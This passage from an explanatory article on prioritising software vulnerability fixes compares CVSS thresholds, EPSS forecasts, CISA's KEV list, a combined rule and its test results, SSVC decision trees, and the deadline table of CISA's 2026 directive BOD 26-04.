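| Not in KEV, EPSS 8.8% or more | Fix within two to four weeks | Monitor |
| Neither | Routine patching | Routine patching |

They tested the rule on 28,377 CVEs published between April 2022 and April 2023. They searched security companies' public reports for evidence of attacks and found 90 of these CVEs described as exploited. In the next table, the numbers of CVEs selected and caught are calculated from their percentages, except for the CVSS workload, which they report directly.

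| Rule | Selected | Exploited flaws caught | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7.0 or more | 16,182 | 81 | 0.5% | 90.0% |
| EPSS 8.8% or more | about 900 | 44 | 4.9% | 48.9% |
| KEV only | about 105 | 78 | 74.3% | 86.7% |
| The chain | about 850 | 77 | 9.1% | 85.6% |

Compared with the severity threshold, the chain reduced the work by about 95% but missed four more exploited flaws. KEV alone caught one more exploited flaw than the chain, with about an eighth of the work. Shimizu and Hashimoto's own results therefore contradict their claim that their method has much higher coverage than KEV alone.

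Shimizu and Hashimoto found that adding EPSS to KEV caught seven more exploited flaws, for a total of 85, but meant handling roughly 850 more flaws. The CVSS step then removed eight of the 85. They consider most of those removals appropriate, because the flaws did limited damage or required local access or a user's help. They acknowledge that two may have been mistakes, since attackers could reach both flaws over a network.

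They also report that combining KEV and EPSS finds 48 exploited flaws that neither would capture individually, but KEV alone caught 41 of these and EPSS alone caught the other 7. The combination therefore adds 41 flaws for someone who was using only EPSS, but only 7 for someone who was using only KEV.

Two features of the test favour KEV. CISA and the security companies probably draw on much of the same evidence, as the authors recognise. The KEV list and the EPSS scores both date from 30 April 2023, the last day of the study period, when many of the attacks had already happened. The test therefore shows which flaws each source had identified by the end, not which ones a defender could have fixed in time. The case for adding EPSS to KEV is that it might give earlier warning, which this study could not measure.

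### Decision trees

SSVC, the decision-tree method that CERT/CC developed as an alternative to CVSS, does no arithmetic with severity. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, and a table gives an action for each combination of answers. The security company Nucleus, in Nucleus Security's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*, describes a version with four questions:

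- Is there no exploit, public proof-of-concept code or active exploitation?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Would they gain partial or total control?
- Would the effect on the organisation's mission and people's well-being be low, medium or high?

These answers give 36 combinations, which lead to actions such as "Track", "Attend" and "Act". This treats ordinal information correctly, because the table's designer decides directly what to do about, say, an automatable flaw with partial control, without having to assume that total control is worth twice as much as partial control. Shimizu and Hashimoto object that assessing thousands of flaws by hand takes too much work, although an organisation can avoid some of it by using answers others have published.

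A decision tree can also use forecasts. CERT/CC's *EPSS → SSVC Intro* describes using EPSS probabilities, together with other data, to help answer the tree's question about exploitation. Spring had recommended something similar in 2022 for organisations whose networks resemble the ones that have the sensors, but noted that there was no consensus on it.

The drawback is that the tree has to turn a probability into a category. If a forecast of 30% or more counts as "active exploitation", the tree treats a flaw at 31% like one that attackers are known to be using, and a flaw at 29% like one with no such evidence. The designer also has to review that cutoff whenever a new EPSS version changes the scores.

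### CISA's 2026 directive

On 10 June 2026, CISA issued *BOD 26-04*, which replaced its severity-based deadlines for US federal civilian agencies. The directive sets deadlines according to four facts: whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in KEV, whether attackers can automate every step of exploitation, and whether they would gain partial or total control.

None of the four is a forecast. KEV status records past exploitation, and exposure describes the machine. Automation comes closest, since attacks that are easy to automate may well be more common, but it covers only whether attackers could automate the attack, not how likely they are to do it.

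CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all sixteen combinations:

| Flaw and machine | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next system upgrade | Next system upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
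| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

The forensic check is a search for signs that attackers have already broken in. CISA publishes the answers to every question except exposure, so an agency mainly needs to know which of its machines outsiders can reach. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that deadlines can change if circumstances change. For example, if an agency takes a machine off the internet, the deadline for fixing an automatable total-control flaw that is not in KEV goes from 3 days to 60.

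The directive can reverse the order a forecast would give. Suppose the 9.8 and 7.2 flaws are both on exposed servers, both give total control and neither is in KEV. Attackers can automate an attack on the 9.8 flaw but can't reliably automate one on the 7.2 flaw, because it requires an administrator's account.

| Rule | CVSS 9.8, forecast 0.2% | CVSS 7.2, forecast 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Fix everything at CVSS 7.0 or more | Fix | Fix |
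| Expected loss, before local factors | Wait | Fix today |
| Shimizu and Hashimoto's chain | Routine patching | Two to four weeks |
| Directive 26-04 | 3 days | 14 days |

The directive's ordering is easiest to defend when a flaw is new. BlueKeep's forecast under the 2019 formula was only 9.6% on the day of publication. But attackers could automate the attack and gain total control, so the directive's table would presumably have given an agency three days to fix it on an exposed machine, without waiting for further evidence. The categories also include exposure, which EPSS leaves out, and do not depend on what a private network of sensors can detect. An auditor can check them, and they do not change when a new version of the model is released.

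The table's weakness is that it sets the same three-day deadline for every exposed, automatable flaw that gives an attacker total control, whether the forecast probability of exploitation is 0.1% or 60%. If an agency receives more of these flaws than it can fix in three days, the table does not help it choose among them. The table also does not account for what a repair costs or how much damage an attack on a particular machine would do.

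Flaws that attackers can exploit only with a user's help could go unfixed for far too long. If an attacker must persuade someone to open a file on an office laptop, the laptop is probably not publicly exposed and the attack probably can't be automated. The deadline for fixing the flaw is then the next system upgrade, however high the forecast probability of exploitation, until attackers have used the flaw and CISA adds it to KEV.

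CISA acknowledges that the directive concentrates on the edge of the network. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”*, CISA's reason is that intruders move through internal networks mainly by using stolen passwords and poor configurations, which patches do not fix. This is a good argument for machines deep inside a network, but a weaker one for the laptop, where opening the file may be how the attacker gets in.

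Thorsten Rosendahl of the security group Cisco Talos argues in Help Net Security that organisations should also consider a flaw's EPSS score. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs advises defenders to combine KEV status, EPSS and local context.

An agency can do this without breaking the directive, because the deadlines are maximums (FedRAMP, 2026). The agency could fix the flaws in each deadline group in order of expected loss, and bring forward any flaw with a high forecast that the table leaves until the next system upgrade. Forecasts would be particularly useful for cloud providers, because FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, tells them to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence otherwise. Without such evidence, every total-control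 flaw on an exposed machine would have a three-day deadline under the directive's table, and forecasts could help a provider decide which to fix first.

Agencies must begin following the deadlines by 7 December 2026, so there are no results yet on whether the categories catch more attacks than a forecast would for the same amount of work.
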